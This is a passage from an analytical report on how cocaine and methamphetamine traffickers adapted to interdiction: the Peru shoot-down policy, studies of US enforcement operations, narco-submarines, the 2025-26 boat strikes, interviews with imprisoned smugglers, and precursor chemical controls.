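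Colombian traffickers' larger adaptation was to replace Peruvian coca with coca grown at home. They expanded Colombian cultivation by more than 56,000 hectares between 1994 and 1998, which Anthony and colleagues estimate cost $140 million. Peruvian farmers had abandoned 66 percent of their illicit coca fields by 1999. After four years of planting, the Colombians had roughly made up for this loss and kept total production steady. The shift was slow and expensive, partly because new coca bushes take about two years to mature.

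The length of the outcome clock therefore depends heavily on the outcome:

| Measure | Effect of the 1995 policy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded flights from Peru to Colombia | From 55 in February to 5 in April | None by 1999 |
| Price of coca base in Peru | Down 75 percent in four months | Late 1999, with a much smaller crop |
| US street price of cocaine | Up 40 percent after about five months | Mid-1996 |

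An official in Lima could call the policy a lasting success even though a police officer in Chicago might not have noticed any effect after the first year or so.

Friesendorf (2005), in *Squeezing the balloon*, concludes that air interdiction was an important cause of the move to Colombia but not the only one. Selective enforcement, flexible traffickers, weak South American security forces, and other local conditions also contributed. In Peru, for example, a fungus devastated coca in the upper Huallaga Valley in 1991, well before the shoot-downs. Friesendorf also found that air interdiction contributed to more cocaine production within Peru and Bolivia, and to more varied smuggling routes and methods.

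Anthony and colleagues estimated how quickly rises in the US street price faded, using a measure called the *relaxation time*. It was 2 months for air operations before the shoot-down policy and 4.5 months afterward, which they took as a sign of greater pressure on traffickers. In models of this kind, the term usually means the time a disturbance takes to shrink to about 37 percent of its original size. A 40 percent price rise would then fall to 15 percent after one relaxation time and about 5 percent after two. On that reading, most of the effect disappeared within four months of its peak in the earlier operations and within nine months in the later one. Anthony and colleagues described these results as early findings from unfinished work.

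### Twenty-one operations and arrests

The White House drug office, the Coast Guard and the Customs Service commissioned a broader study from the consulting firm Abt Associates. In *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Enforcement Operations on Drug Smuggling, 1991-1999*, Layne, Bruen and colleagues (2001) examined 21 operations and events, including arrests of leading traffickers, and interviewed imprisoned smugglers. They use "deterrence" in an unusual sense, to mean pushing smugglers onto a worse route or method, which this report calls displacement.

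They estimated effects on price with *transfer-function models*, which allow an event to affect prices gradually and after a delay. Their baseline accounted for seasons, weather, the number of patrols and the fact that each month's price tends to resemble the previous month's. They then added each event and chose the delay that fit best, trying four to six months for operations in South America and zero to two months for everything else. They did this for retail and wholesale prices, both nationally and near the Mexican border.

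To analyze traffic, Layne and colleagues applied *Poisson models*, a standard tool for counts of infrequent events, to monthly counts of known cocaine shipments by air and by sea on ten routes. They checked whether, during an operation, shipments fell on the targeted routes relative to the others. Because extra patrols also spot more smugglers, the researchers repeated the analysis using only shipments that intelligence had corroborated. They could not test the South American operations this way because those affected every route at once.

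The table lists the operations and the arrest that had an effect on either measure. Price rises are per pure gram.

| Operation or event | Dates | Price rise | Delay | Traffic shifted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support Justice III | Nov 1991 – Apr 1992 | $30 retail, $3.53 wholesale | 4–5 months | Not tested |
| Support Justice IV | Jan 1993 – Apr 1994 | $3.14 wholesale, border only | 5 months | Not tested |
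| Shoot-down policy | Mar – Nov 1995 | $26 retail, $3.53 wholesale | 6 months | Not tested |
| Arrest of the Orejuela brothers | Jun – Aug 1995 | $33 retail, $4.71 wholesale | 0–1 month | Not tested |
| Border Shield and Gulf Shield | From Mar 1997 | $30 retail, $4.52 wholesale | 1–2 months | Yes |
| Hard Line | Feb 1995 – Jul 1997 | Up to $46 retail, border only | None | In one analysis |
| Conjuntos II | Dec 1998 | $95 retail, border only | 1 month | No |
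| Gateway | Mar 1996 – Feb 1998 | None | – | Yes |
| River Sweep | From Feb 1998 | None | – | Yes |
| White Shark III | Jul – Sep 1997 | None | – | In one analysis |
| Two Dozen | Feb 1999 | None | – | In one analysis |

Other arrests and deaths of major Mexican traffickers also raised retail prices near the border, by $68 after one month. Several operations had no measurable effect on prices or traffic.

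Gateway targeted all forms of smuggling through Puerto Rico for two years. It shifted traffic but did not change prices. River Sweep, which targeted Haitian freighters in Miami, had the same result. Layne and colleagues concluded that such operations forced smugglers to change routes or methods, but that prices did not rise because alternatives were available. SOAR, the simulation of smugglers choosing among eleven routes, had predicted much the same thing in 1988. The South American operations took place closer to the source, where smugglers had fewer ways around them.

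Some of these results may be due to chance. The study compared 17 events with four price series at up to three delays, which makes about 200 comparisons, and found 15 significant effects. All 15 are price increases, however, and chance alone should have produced some decreases. The delays found for South American operations give little support to IDA's estimate of five months, because Layne and colleagues considered only delays of four to six months for those operations.

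The models give only an average over each operation, so they don't show exactly how fast smugglers reacted. Two Dozen lasted one month and White Shark III lasted three, so if those shifts in traffic were real, smugglers reacted within weeks. But they may not have found new routes. Traffic on the targeted route would also fall relative to the others if smugglers stayed at home until the patrols left.

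A few of the price models include a decay rate, which implies a relaxation time. Support Justice III's effect on retail prices near the border fell each month to about 57 percent of its level the month before. This gives a relaxation time of about 1.8 months, close to IDA's 2 months. Both analyses used the same Drug Enforcement Administration records of undercover purchases, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The same calculation gives 2.8 months for the arrest of the Orejuela brothers, who led Colombia's Cali cartel, and about 7 months for Hard Line.

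### The dispute over causes

A National Research Council committee had criticized IDA's approach before these two studies appeared. Its *Assessment of Two Cost-Effectiveness Studies on Cocaine Control Policy* (1999) examined a 1997 IDA study by Crane, Rivolo and Comfort, which had matched eight interdiction operations to changes in the street price.

Part of the critique was that IDA's cocaine price index could rise even if no dealer had changed a price. IDA took the median of each batch of 100 undercover purchases, large and small together, and agents do not buy at random. A gram costs nearly four times as much at retail as at wholesale, so a few months of more small purchases could push the index up. IDA also gave no margins of error, so a reader could not tell a real rise from noise.

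The committee also could not find out how IDA chose its eight "major" operations, even after a classified briefing. If the researchers picked operations because prices rose afterward, the match would not be evidence that the operations raised prices. In the 2000 paper, Anthony and colleagues define a major operation as one with the potential to do serious structural damage to the business, which still leaves much to judgment. They support the index better, with statistical tests showing that retail and wholesale prices rise and fall in proportion.

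The most damaging objection was that the amount of base crossing the air bridge began declining before the shoot-downs, so fear of being shot down cannot explain that earlier decline. According to the National Research Council, IDA's own charts showed the amount falling for more than two years before the shoot-downs. About six months before they began, the decline sped up and the price of base dropped sharply.

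The later paper differs on the price of base. It cites a United Nations series in which the price rises from about $600 a kilogram to well over $800 by November 1994, then drops only slightly before March 1995. Anthony and colleagues distrust the other series, from a Peruvian government project, for this period because the United States had stopped funding its collection and embassy staff suspected that the collectors were resubmitting old figures. This weakens the committee's objection about prices but does not settle when the amount of base began to fall.

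IDA and Abt also disagree about what else moved the market. Anthony and colleagues' clearest example is a price spike in the spring of 1997, four months after Colombian police began raiding a huge laboratory complex. Prices returned to normal by about the tenth month. Layne and colleagues left the raids out of their events and attributed the high prices largely to hurricanes. Their weather variable was high from April to June, mostly before the Atlantic hurricane season, so it may reflect that year's El Niño, which they also counted. Anthony and colleagues cite Frontier Shield, an operation in the eastern Caribbean, as support for their deterrence curve, but Layne and colleagues found that it affected neither prices nor traffic.

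These disputes rest on an older one about how smugglers respond to losses abroad. Many economists expected them to replace the lost crop elsewhere and pass on the extra cost, which is tiny compared with the street price. Anthony and colleagues reply that each dealer along the chain must add a percentage rather than a fixed sum, because a cost of 18 cents a gram near the source was followed by a rise of about $18 on US streets. However, the 18 cents is the fall in price in Peru, and they assume a comparable rise in Colombia, for which they had only scattered prices. A temporary shortage can also raise prices by far more than it raises anyone's costs, because dealers charge what the remaining buyers will pay. The spike is therefore weak evidence of what a permanent increase in smuggling costs would do.

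Anthony and colleagues also dispute that traffickers can always adjust. They argue that market models assume time to find a new balance, whereas effective interdiction is "so sudden and broadly coordinated that trafficker networks cannot adapt efficiently." The Peruvian operation was sudden, and air traffic did not recover, but it wasn't broad. It left the rivers and Brazilian airspace open and did nothing to stop planting in Colombia. A better test was a 1999 operation against fast smuggling boats in the western Caribbean, for which several agencies planned joint attacks on the main routes. Anthony and colleagues report that it had cut traffic there by more than 80 percent by the end of the year, but they were writing too soon afterward to know how long the drop would last.

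The Committee on Data and Research for Policy on Illegal Drugs, which wrote the critique of IDA, also rejected RAND's 1994 economic modeling study, *Controlling Cocaine*, as a basis for policy, because plausible changes in its assumptions could reverse its conclusions. RAND's *Response to the National Research Council's Assessment of RAND's "Controlling Cocaine" Study* (Caulkins, Chiesa and Everingham, 2000) argued that most of the criticisms rested on an incomplete understanding of the model or made no important difference to its results.

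### Why a short price spike is hard to read

The National Research Council pointed out that, apart from a lasting change in 1989, none of the price rises in IDA's data lasted more than about a year. A price can return to normal because smugglers have found a way around the defense or because the defense has been withdrawn. In the second case smugglers may not have adapted at all, so the length of a price rise is not necessarily the time they needed to adapt.

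Support Justice III lasted about five months, and its effect took four or five months to reach US streets, so the operation was over or nearly over by the time prices rose. The later fall in prices therefore shows how fast supply recovered once pressure ended, not how long smugglers would have needed to defeat a permanent operation.

The shoot-down policy's fading effect on prices is harder to explain, because Peru kept the policy in force. The US street price was back at its old level by mid-1996. According to the National Research Council, IDA's 1997 study suggested that production may have adapted after about a year, or that prices may have fallen because the Cali cartel's leaders were arrested. The pause in radar support in December 1995 is another possible explanation. With a five-month delay, its effect should have reached US streets around May 1996, and Peruvian traffic stayed higher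 for months after the radar returned. New Colombian fields are less likely to explain such an early return to the old price, unless traffickers had planted them by 1994, as Anthony and colleagues suspect some had.

Layne and colleagues cannot resolve this, because they decided in advance that the policy lasted from March to November 1995. They estimated a six-month delay in its effect, so the prices in their model rise from September 1995 to May 1996 and then fall, regardless of what smugglers did.

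Later prices are more informative. Flights from Peru stayed rare through 1997 and 1998, so the defense was working as intended. But by about October 1997, after the spring spike had passed, the US street price was back at its usual floor of $55 a gram. By then traffickers must have been supplying the US market without the air bridge. Measured by street price, they therefore took at most about two and a half years to adapt, and perhaps little more than one if they had already done so by mid-1996.

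Anthony and colleagues point to one measure that did not rebound. The share of US workers who tested positive for cocaine fell from about 1.2 percent in 1994 to 0.8 percent by the end of the decade. They interpret this as a lasting reduction in casual use. But they attribute an earlier rise in the same series to changes in who was being tested, and such changes could also have contributed to the fall.

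## Case histories of detection technology and smugglers' answers to it

Price and traffic statistics can suggest when smugglers recovered from an operation, but not how. Case histories describe what officers deployed, what smugglers did next and what it cost them. Their dates are less reliable, because officials record when they find a new method, and smugglers may already have used it for years.

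### From fast boats to vessels without crews

In the 1980s smugglers moved cocaine north in small planes and in "go-fasts," multi-engine powerboats that carry one or two tonnes. Better radar and more patrols made both riskier. Smugglers' best-known answer was the semi-submersible, a home-built boat that rides so low in the water that little of it shows. Ramirez and Bunker, in *Narco-Submarines*, a 2014 collection from a US Army research office, note that most of these vessels cannot dive.

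The Colombian navy seized its first semi-submersible in 1993, near the Caribbean island of Providencia. Smugglers may have tried the idea earlier. Grey Dynamics, a private intelligence firm, says US authorities found an uncrewed semi-submersible, built to be towed, in Florida in 1988.

It is hard to say which defense prompted smugglers to build semi-submersibles. Colombia's coast guard bought its first boats in 1994. An agreement with the United States on stopping drug traffic at sea took effect in February 1997, and by 1998 the Colombians had radar stations and boats fast enough to catch some go-fasts. If those measures were the defense, the first semi-submersible came at least a year before them. RUSI's *Uncrewed and Under the Radar*, a 2025 commentary from a British defense think tank, instead traces the semi-submersible to pressure on go-fasts in the 1980s, which would mean smugglers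 took several years to respond.

The method took much longer to spread, about ten years measured from the late 1990s, when Colombia began to catch go-fast boats. The US task force that tracks smugglers in the transit zone first detected a semi-submersible at sea in 2006. Authorities around the world seized 19 of them from 1993 through 2007, then 34 in the next two years. The task force counted as many as 60 trips in 2009, enough to move 330 tonnes a year. The method took even longer to spread from the Pacific to the Caribbean. The U.S. Coast Guard's *First Caribbean drug sub bust* (2011) describes a seizure that July, five years after the vessels began to appear in the eastern Pacific.

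Officials were slow to see the surge and then overestimated it. According to gCaptain, a shipping news site, Coast Guard intelligence officers predicted 85 cases in one year and 120 in the next.

| Vessel | First recorded | Became common | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-submersible | 1993 | 2008–2009 | $750,000 to $1 million |
| Submarine that can dive | 1994 | No clear evidence of successful use by 2014 | $2 million to $4 million |
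| Uncrewed vessel that steers itself | 2014 | No seizure with drugs aboard by 2025 | Up to $50,000 more than a crewed one |

A million-dollar vessel carrying a full ten tonnes adds about $100 to the cost of each kilogram if the crew sinks it after one trip. With a three-tonne load, which the Coast Guard found on one off Costa Rica in 2006, it adds about $330. RUSI cites a US wholesale price of $30,000 a kilogram, so even with the smaller load the vessel costs smugglers only about 1 percent of what the cargo is worth, before they pay the crew.

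By June 2012 the task force had documented 214 trips and helped to stop 45 of them, or 21 percent. The true rate was lower, because some trips went unnoticed. Officers could have done better with existing equipment. In Ramirez and Bunker's collection, Mark Morris, a US Navy captain who had worked at the embassy in Colombia, writes that a ship alone has a 5 percent chance of detecting a smuggling vessel when it has good intelligence about where to look. A helicopter on board raises that to 30 percent, and a patrol plane to 70 percent.

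The main problem was a shortage of ships and aircraft. In March 2014 the general in charge of US forces in the region told Congress that he could not pursue 74 percent of suspected smuggling at sea. Most of these cases were lost after detection, so a better sensor would mainly have found more boats that he could not pursue. The problem has still not been fixed. Twenty years after the task force first detected a semi-submersible, the Coast Guard described them as commonly used in the eastern Pacific, in a March 2026 statement quoted in The Signal's *Coast Guard intercepts semi-submersible in Pacific carrying 17,600 pounds of cocaine* (2026).

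Javier Guerrero Castro, who studies smuggling technology and contributed to the same collection, argues that builders explored several designs at once rather than moving to a more advanced vessel with each new defense. No method has disappeared. Layne and colleagues, writing in 2001, described a move in the opposite direction, from low-profile boats to go-fasts, because go-fasts were easier to detect but much harder to catch. In 2009, when semi-submersibles seemed to be everywhere, traffickers also sent out hundreds of small single-engine boats carrying 100 to 200 kilograms each. These kept to coastal waters, where US ships could not stop them and local police could stop only a few.

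Submarines that can dive are the clearest case of a workaround that did not spread. Smugglers had prototypes by the mid-1990s. In 2000 police found a half-built 30-meter submarine near Bogotá, more than 350 miles from the nearest coast, and two more turned up in 2010 and 2011. A contributor to Ramirez and Bunker's collection called their capacity a "game changer," but the two editors found no clear evidence that anyone had operated one successfully.

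Guerrero argues that a diving submarine takes expert knowledge, which is hard to pass on. Semi-submersibles use skills that people in Pacific fishing communities already had, such as working with fiberglass. When similar vessels appeared on the Caribbean coast, residents told him that the builders had come from the Pacific. If he is right, how fast a workaround spreads depends less on how clever it is than on how many people can learn to do it.

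Uncrewed vessels have also been slow to arrive. The Colombian navy found one in 2014, and Spanish police found three under construction near Cádiz in 2022. In 2025, the Colombian navy captured another in the Caribbean that could carry an estimated 1,500 kilograms for 500 to 800 nautical miles, while earlier ones could carry at most 200 kilograms for 50 kilometers. The captured vessel was empty and probably on a test run. RUSI dates the capture to 2 July, but The Maritime Executive's *Colombian Navy Captures Unmanned Narco-Sub with Starlink Connection* (2025) reports that the navy found the vessel in April, two or three months earlier, and announced it in July.

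RUSI calculates that leaving a crew of three off a smuggling vessel makes room for another 240 kilograms of cocaine, worth about $7 million, while the automation costs no more than $50,000. Yet after eleven years smugglers had not obviously switched to uncrewed vessels, which suggests that the calculation omits something. The most likely omission, which RUSI mentions, is that nobody is aboard to fix a breakdown, so a minor fault can lose the whole cargo. RUSI also considers it plausible that uncrewed vessels already operate regularly without being caught, but offers no direct evidence.

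### Border crossings and ports

When smugglers hide drugs in legal trade, it is harder to tell why they succeed. The number of commercial trucks crossing from Mexico to the United States rose from 1.9 million in 1992 to 3.9 million in 1998, and customs officers had to shorten their searches to keep traffic moving. Smugglers who got through in those years may have found a way around any new detection equipment, or officers may have had too little time to inspect their trucks properly.

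Smugglers have a documented answer to one detection technology, the ion scanner, which detects microscopic traces of drugs. By 2001, according to Layne and colleagues, smugglers had improved their packaging in response. Neither the scanners' introduction nor the change in packaging has a precise date, so the lag is unknown. Layne and colleagues also examined Brass Ring, a six-month operation in 1998 against smuggling through the ports of entry on the Mexican border, and found no effect on prices or traffic.

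Smugglers can get around any scanner by using corrupt insiders. In Puerto Rico, criminal groups bribed dock workers, airline employees, mechanics and officials. Colombian traffickers also paid local organizations up to 20 percent of a load for their help, which made this method far more expensive than using a semi-submersible. The expense was worthwhile because cocaine that reached Puerto Rico, a US territory, was unlikely to face another customs inspection on its way to the mainland.

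Puerto Rico also shows that the data can be hard to interpret. Estimated cocaine arrivals there and in the US Virgin Islands rose from 11 tonnes in 1996 to 42 tonnes in 1997, in the middle of Gateway, the operation there that, according to Layne and colleagues, had shifted traffic. Smugglers may have changed methods without leaving the island, or the extra searching may have raised the estimate.

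Other workarounds avoid the inspection point. Felbab-Brown describes traffickers returning to tunnels while also adopting drones. In 2006 Spanish police seized a small submarine near Vigo that smugglers had planned to use for collecting cocaine from a ship offshore. Smugglers also attach containers of drugs to the hulls of cargo ships below the waterline. Officials had documented this method by early 2011, and police found 101 kilograms on a ship in Rotterdam in 2013 and 108 kilograms on one in Scotland in 2014. These loads are small compared with the tonnes that a semi-submersible carries, so smugglers who attach drugs to hulls avoid inspection but can move far less.

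The best-documented response to stricter checks came after Dutch authorities began, in the early 2000s, to search every passenger arriving in Amsterdam from the Netherlands Antilles, a group of Caribbean islands. They caught more couriers at first, then far fewer. Around the same time, other authorities noticed a surge of cocaine reaching Europe through West Africa. Peter Reuter, in an essay summarized by the news organization InSight Crime, accepts that the searches probably pushed smuggling toward West Africa. Cocaine on both routes passed through Venezuela, which supports his view.

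He is more skeptical elsewhere, because reliable figures on the flow along any one route hardly exist and traffickers also choose countries for their location, corruption and language. Central America's larger role after Mexico's crackdown on its cartels seems to him an expansion of the trade, since Mexico remained the main way into the United States. This objection also applies to NarcoLogic's account of Central America.

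### The boat strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 2 September 2025 US forces began destroying boats they suspected of carrying drugs, at first in the Caribbean. By mid-October 2026 they had destroyed more than 70 boats and killed nearly 240 people, according to US figures cited in *Trump's Deadly Crusade Exposed as Disastrous Flop* (Kimmins, 2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Legal analysts have denounced the strikes as executions without trial.

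The best evidence on smugglers' response is an assessment by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Inland News Today's *Deadly U.S. boat strikes have failed to curb cocaine supply* (2026), an abridged version of a Washington Post story, describes what the Post's reporters read in it. Two months into the U.S. campaign of boat strikes, DEA analysts preliminarily found that the strikes had disrupted routes and raised cocaine prices. By the later assessment, prices had returned to their earlier level. The story appeared on 27 July 2026, so prices recovered less than eleven months after the campaign began, and possibly much sooner.

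Prices fell while the campaign was still under way, so the fall was not simply a result of the pressure ending. But adaptation may not fully explain it either. Colombia was producing more cocaine than ever, according to United Nations researchers, so prices might have dropped below their old level without the strikes. A Pentagon spokesman argued that the traffickers' adaptation showed that the campaign was imposing "systemic friction." If so, the friction should widen the gap between export and import prices, the measure that Reuter proposed in 1988. President Trump's claim in June 2026 that drugs arriving by sea were down by 97 percent is hard to reconcile with the DEA's findings.

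The DEA reported that traffickers had moved to larger boats and were staying close to coastlines, where US forces are less likely to fire. Curaçao Chronicle's *U.S. Drug Boat Campaign Disrupts Routes but Fails to Stop Cocaine Flow* also lists aircraft among the traffickers' alternatives. Kimmins mentions river routes through the Amazon, freight containers, semi-submersibles and more frequent use of containers attached to ships' hulls.

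Hardly any of these methods were new. Smugglers were keeping to coastal waters in 2009 and attaching drugs to hulls by 2011. Their time to a first workaround was almost zero because they already had the methods and only had to use them more.

The deterrence threshold from the Peru studies helps explain how the strikes could frighten crews without reducing supply. Seventy boats in 13 months is about 5.4 a month. Anthony and colleagues advised planners to aim for a risk of about 3 percent, and 5.4 boats a month exceeds that if fewer than 180 make the trip. Nobody knows how many do, and boat crews may not respond to risk as pilots did. But the strikes could plausibly have made the open sea so dangerous that many crews took jobs on safer routes instead. Switching was easier off Colombia, where a crew could take the same speedboat and stay near the shore, than in Peru, where the alternatives were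 slow and expensive.

The campaign may also have weakened other defenses. *Drug cartels adapt as US boat strikes fail to curb cocaine, fentanyl* (Oyer, 2026) says that allied governments have balked at sharing intelligence, and that the Post reported the strikes were undermining traditional investigative methods. Investigators cannot question a crew that dies at sea or turn its members into witnesses, and experienced smugglers say witnesses are what they fear.

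### What imprisoned smugglers feared

Layne and colleagues interviewed 34 high-level cocaine smugglers in ten federal prisons for their study of enforcement in the 1990s. The smugglers had made an average of 30 trips, and more than half reported typical loads of at least 500 kilograms. Scott Decker and Margaret Townsend Chapman, who coauthored the study, later wrote a book about the interviews, *Drug Smugglers on Drug Smuggling* (2008), so the two works are not independent evidence.

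The smugglers worried little about detection at sea. They thought officers were unlikely to spot them, catch them if they did, or find the drugs if they caught them. Fifteen had used boats with hidden compartments, and officers had boarded and released almost all of those boats. One in ten called patrol planes and radar balloons a definite deterrent, but even these smugglers found ways around the balloons and waited for the planes to leave.

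The smugglers feared informants by far the most. "If it hadn't been for a snitch, I could have done it indefinitely," one said. The researchers also asked them whether they would keep smuggling at various levels of risk and punishment.

| Prospect | Share who would continue |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 chance of arrest | 100% |
| 10 in 100 chance of arrest | 94% |
| 50 in 100 chance of arrest | 63% |
| 1 in 100 chance of conviction | 100% |
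| 10 in 100 chance of conviction | 71% |
| 25 in 100 chance of conviction | 0% |
| 5 years in prison | 100% |
| 10 years in prison | 75% |
| 25 years in prison | 0% |

These percentages are rough because many of the smugglers could not think in probabilities and only 12 answered the questions about conviction. The reporting also contains some error, since no whole number of people out of 12 makes 71 percent.

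The answers about arrest don't fit the deterrence curve that Anthony and colleagues drew from earlier prison interviews. On that curve, with a threshold of 2 to 5 percent, only 19 to 49 percent of smugglers would continue at a 10 percent risk, and fewer than 10 percent would continue at a 50 percent risk. Layne and colleagues acknowledged the apparent contradiction and replied that their sample was entirely different, made up of people who had run large loads for years and would be expected to be harder to scare. The word "arrest" may also explain part of the gap, because before their own trials most of these smugglers had thought they were unlikely to be convicted even if caught. Their answers about conviction are closer to the curve.

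The finding about 25-year sentences also needs care. Everyone said that such a sentence would have stopped them, but they were serving about 25 years on average and had expected about ten. Many had also not known that US prosecutors could convict them of conspiracy for arranging a shipment, even if they never touched any drugs. Layne and colleagues suggested printing typical sentences in Colombian and Mexican newspapers, because a penalty can deter only people who know about it.

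Every person in the sample had been caught, which may exaggerate how much informants matter. Smugglers whom an informant betrayed will naturally rate informants as the main danger, while those still at work might name something else. Still, there is good reason to expect informants to be harder to work around than radar, since a smuggler can locate and test a radar but cannot safely test an associate. The usual precaution was to work only with relatives, old partners and people whom somebody could vouch for, which reduces the risk but limits whom a smuggler can hire and how fast the business can grow. The threat of informants gives smugglers a second reason to use uncrewed vessels, which leave fewer people who can talk.

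### How smugglers learn

The smugglers read about major operations in newspapers and Colombian weeklies, and many kept track of what the Coast Guard and Customs were doing. None described a systematic way of collecting and sharing information. News passed within a transport crew, and sometimes between crews that worked for the same broker. SOAR's assumption of instant sharing therefore overstates how fast information spread among smugglers. Layne and colleagues nevertheless concluded that smugglers changed routes or methods quickly enough when a special operation or a new surveillance technology appeared, though they did not quantify how quickly.

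Enforcement sometimes speeds up the sharing of smugglers' knowledge. When the leaders of the big Colombian cartels went to prison or surrendered, their employees kept their skills and contacts. "It all spread around," said one smuggler. Traffickers reorganized into smaller groups, each of which handled a task such as supply, transport or money laundering. Each group knew little about the others, so an arrest in one revealed less about the rest.

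The political scientist Michael Kenney calls this kind of contest *competitive adaptation*. In *From Pablo to Osama* (2007), he argues that traffickers and police learn from each other's moves, but under different conditions. Trafficking networks are small and have few layers of management, so they can change a practice as soon as a handful of people agree. Police agencies have more money and force, but they must work within laws and budgets and coordinate with other agencies. Kenney also stresses the know-how that people pick up on the job, which fits the story of the traveling boatbuilders.

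His account explains why smugglers might usually move first, but not why they sometimes take a decade. The delay also depends on how much they lose by keeping the old method. As long as go-fasts and fishing boats got through often enough, few smugglers had a reason to pay for a semi-submersible, even though the design existed.

### Defenses that lasted

Felbab-Brown gives no figures for the success of car anti-theft devices and ships' safe rooms, and does not explain why criminals failed to overcome them. One likely reason is that the immediate victims, car owners and ship crews, want the defense to work and call for help when it fails. In a drug deal, the buyer and seller both want it to go through, and neither will report it.

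Smugglers can also gain more from a single success than car thieves do. A smuggler who finds an unwatched stretch of coast can send tonnes of cocaine through it until somebody notices, while a thief who defeats the lock on one car gets only that car, unless the same trick opens every car of that model.

The defense against pirates relied on both safe rooms and naval patrols. A safe room could only hold pirates off for a while, and the patrols needed that time to reach the ship. The defense may therefore have lasted only because navies kept paying for the patrols. Peru's shoot-down policy similarly depended on US radar support.

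Drug enforcement has also had lasting successes, if success is measured narrowly. Drug flights from Peru had not recovered four years after the shoot-downs began, and couriers largely disappeared from flights between the Antilles and Amsterdam. In both cases the authorities made one route very risky for nearly everyone who used it. Cocaine kept arriving by other routes, so whether these defenses lasted depends on whether they were meant to close a route or to reduce supply.

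### The cases that nobody writes up

Estimates of adaptation times based on stories like these suffer from selection bias, because people write histories of workarounds that succeeded. Much has been written about the semi-submersible, but nothing about the smuggler who tried something for three months, lost two loads and went back to fishing boats, or about the defense that worked so well that nobody found a way past it. A collection of famous workarounds will therefore make adaptation look more certain than it is, and probably faster.

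Seizure records have a different bias. Guerrero concedes that they cover only "unsuccessful criminals," and that nobody knows how many vessels sank. They overrepresent designs that are easy to catch, while designs that work appear late or never, so the first workaround seems to come later than it did.

A fairer method is to choose a list of defenses before knowing how they turned out, then follow each one forward. Layne and colleagues came closest to this with their 21 operations and events. Several of those had no measurable effect, so smugglers had little or nothing to recover from, and a historian who began with the most inventive smugglers would have missed them. But the list came from agency documents and officials' comments on a draft, so it may omit operations that the agencies had forgotten.

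## Chemical controls as natural experiments

Laws that restrict drug-making chemicals give researchers a more complete list of defenses to study, because each law has a text and a starting date whether or not it worked. Researchers don't have to rely on officials' memories of past operations. The effects of these laws are the best-measured part of the drug record, and they range from a price rise that disappeared in four months to a fall in cocaine use that had hardly reversed after eight years.

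### What a dated law makes possible

A restriction on one chemical is a *natural experiment*. Researchers did not arrange it, but they can analyze it somewhat like a trial because it starts on a known date and should affect some drugs but not others. Large methamphetamine producers in the 1990s relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are used in cold medicines but are not needed to make cocaine or heroin. If methamphetamine becomes scarce just as a restriction on ephedrine begins, while heroin and cocaine remain available, a general police crackdown is an unlikely explanation. Only nine factories worldwide produced the two chemicals, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarizes reporting by the Portland Oregonian.

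Most researchers measure the change with *interrupted time-series analysis*. They take a monthly series, such as hospital admissions, and fit a model of its trend, its seasonal swings and the tendency of one month to resemble the last. Then they test whether the level shifts when the law takes effect. In its simplest form the model is:

Y = N + ω × S

Here Y is the number of admissions in a given month, N is the number the model predicts without the law, S is 0 before the law and 1 afterward, and ω (omega) is the law's effect. Suppose admissions have been rising by 2 a month and reach 100 just before the law, then drop to 70 in the first month after it and go on rising at the same rate. The model predicts 102 for that first month, so ω is −32. Comparing the average of the year before with the average of the year after would show a drop of only 8, because the upward trend offsets the rest.

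The method's weakness is that ω includes the effect of anything else that happened at the same time. Researchers guard against this by running the same analysis on a control series that the law should not affect, such as heroin admissions or laboratory seizures in a neighboring state. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviews twelve studies in which a team led by James K. Cunningham used this method to examine 26 regulations. All but two had a control series.

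### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

In mid-1995 the US government closed a company that was diverting chemicals to methamphetamine producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent, so a user needed four and a half times as much powder for the same dose. In California, methamphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, treatment admissions by 35 percent and felony arrests for the drug by 50 percent. The share of arrestees who tested positive for it fell by 55 percent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

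The price returned to its original level within four months, but purity, admissions and arrests took up to 18 months to approach theirs. Measuring the adaptation lag by price alone would therefore make it seem less than a quarter as long. Even 18 months may understate the lag, because methamphetamine use was growing before the shortage and the market would probably have passed its old level if the shortage had not happened.

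It is harder to say which action caused the shortage. Cunningham's team attributes a fall in purity of 68 percentage points across the continental United States to a federal rule on ephedrine products, which it dates to August 1995. Dobkin and Nicosia attribute a fall of 70 points in California to the company's closure. These two falls are almost certainly the same event. A third possible cause is that US and foreign officials blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of ephedrine on its way to drug cartels over the 18 months ending in 1995, as Correctional News reports. All three actions removed the same ingredient, so the overlap barely weakens the claim that a shortage of precursors can disrupt the market. But it means we can't tell whether the law would have worked without the closure.

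### How long the effects lasted

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, searched 13 databases for every quantitative study of precursor controls. They found 26 studies of 37 interventions, and classed 14 interventions as effective and 23 as ineffective. The effective interventions were both company closures, five of the ten wholesale rules, and only seven of the 25 retail rules.

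The count of 14 is generous because it includes both the 1995 closure and the 1995 rule, as well as interventions that changed only one measure. For example, Mississippi began requiring prescriptions for medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine in 2010. This requirement counts as effective because seizures of illegal laboratories fell by 50 to 77 percent, although the price of methamphetamine did not change.

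The table gives the durations that Giommoni and colleagues report. The 1989 law, the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, appears three times because it covered chemicals used to make three drugs.

| Restriction | Drug | Initial effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 act | Heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2–5 years |
| 1989 act | Cocaine | Price up 36%, purity down 4% | 1–2 years |
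| 1989 act | Methamphetamine | Purity down 17 points | Recovery began after 3 years; purity was above 80% of its old level within 5 |
| 1995 company closure | Methamphetamine | Price tripled, purity down 70 points | 4 months for price, 18 months for most other measures |
| 1995 rule on ephedrine products | Methamphetamine | Hospital admissions down 48–71% | Recovery began after 6 months; arrests stayed lower for up to 2 years |
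| 1997 rule on pseudoephedrine products | Methamphetamine | Hospital admissions down 25–77% | Recovery began after 1 year; treatment admissions stayed lower for 4 |
| 2005 Mexican limits on pseudoephedrine imports | Methamphetamine | Treatment admissions down 11–12% in Texas and Mexico | 1 year |
| 2007 closure of a Mexican importer | Methamphetamine | Past-year use in the US down 35% | Partial recovery in 2013, still lower in 2014 |
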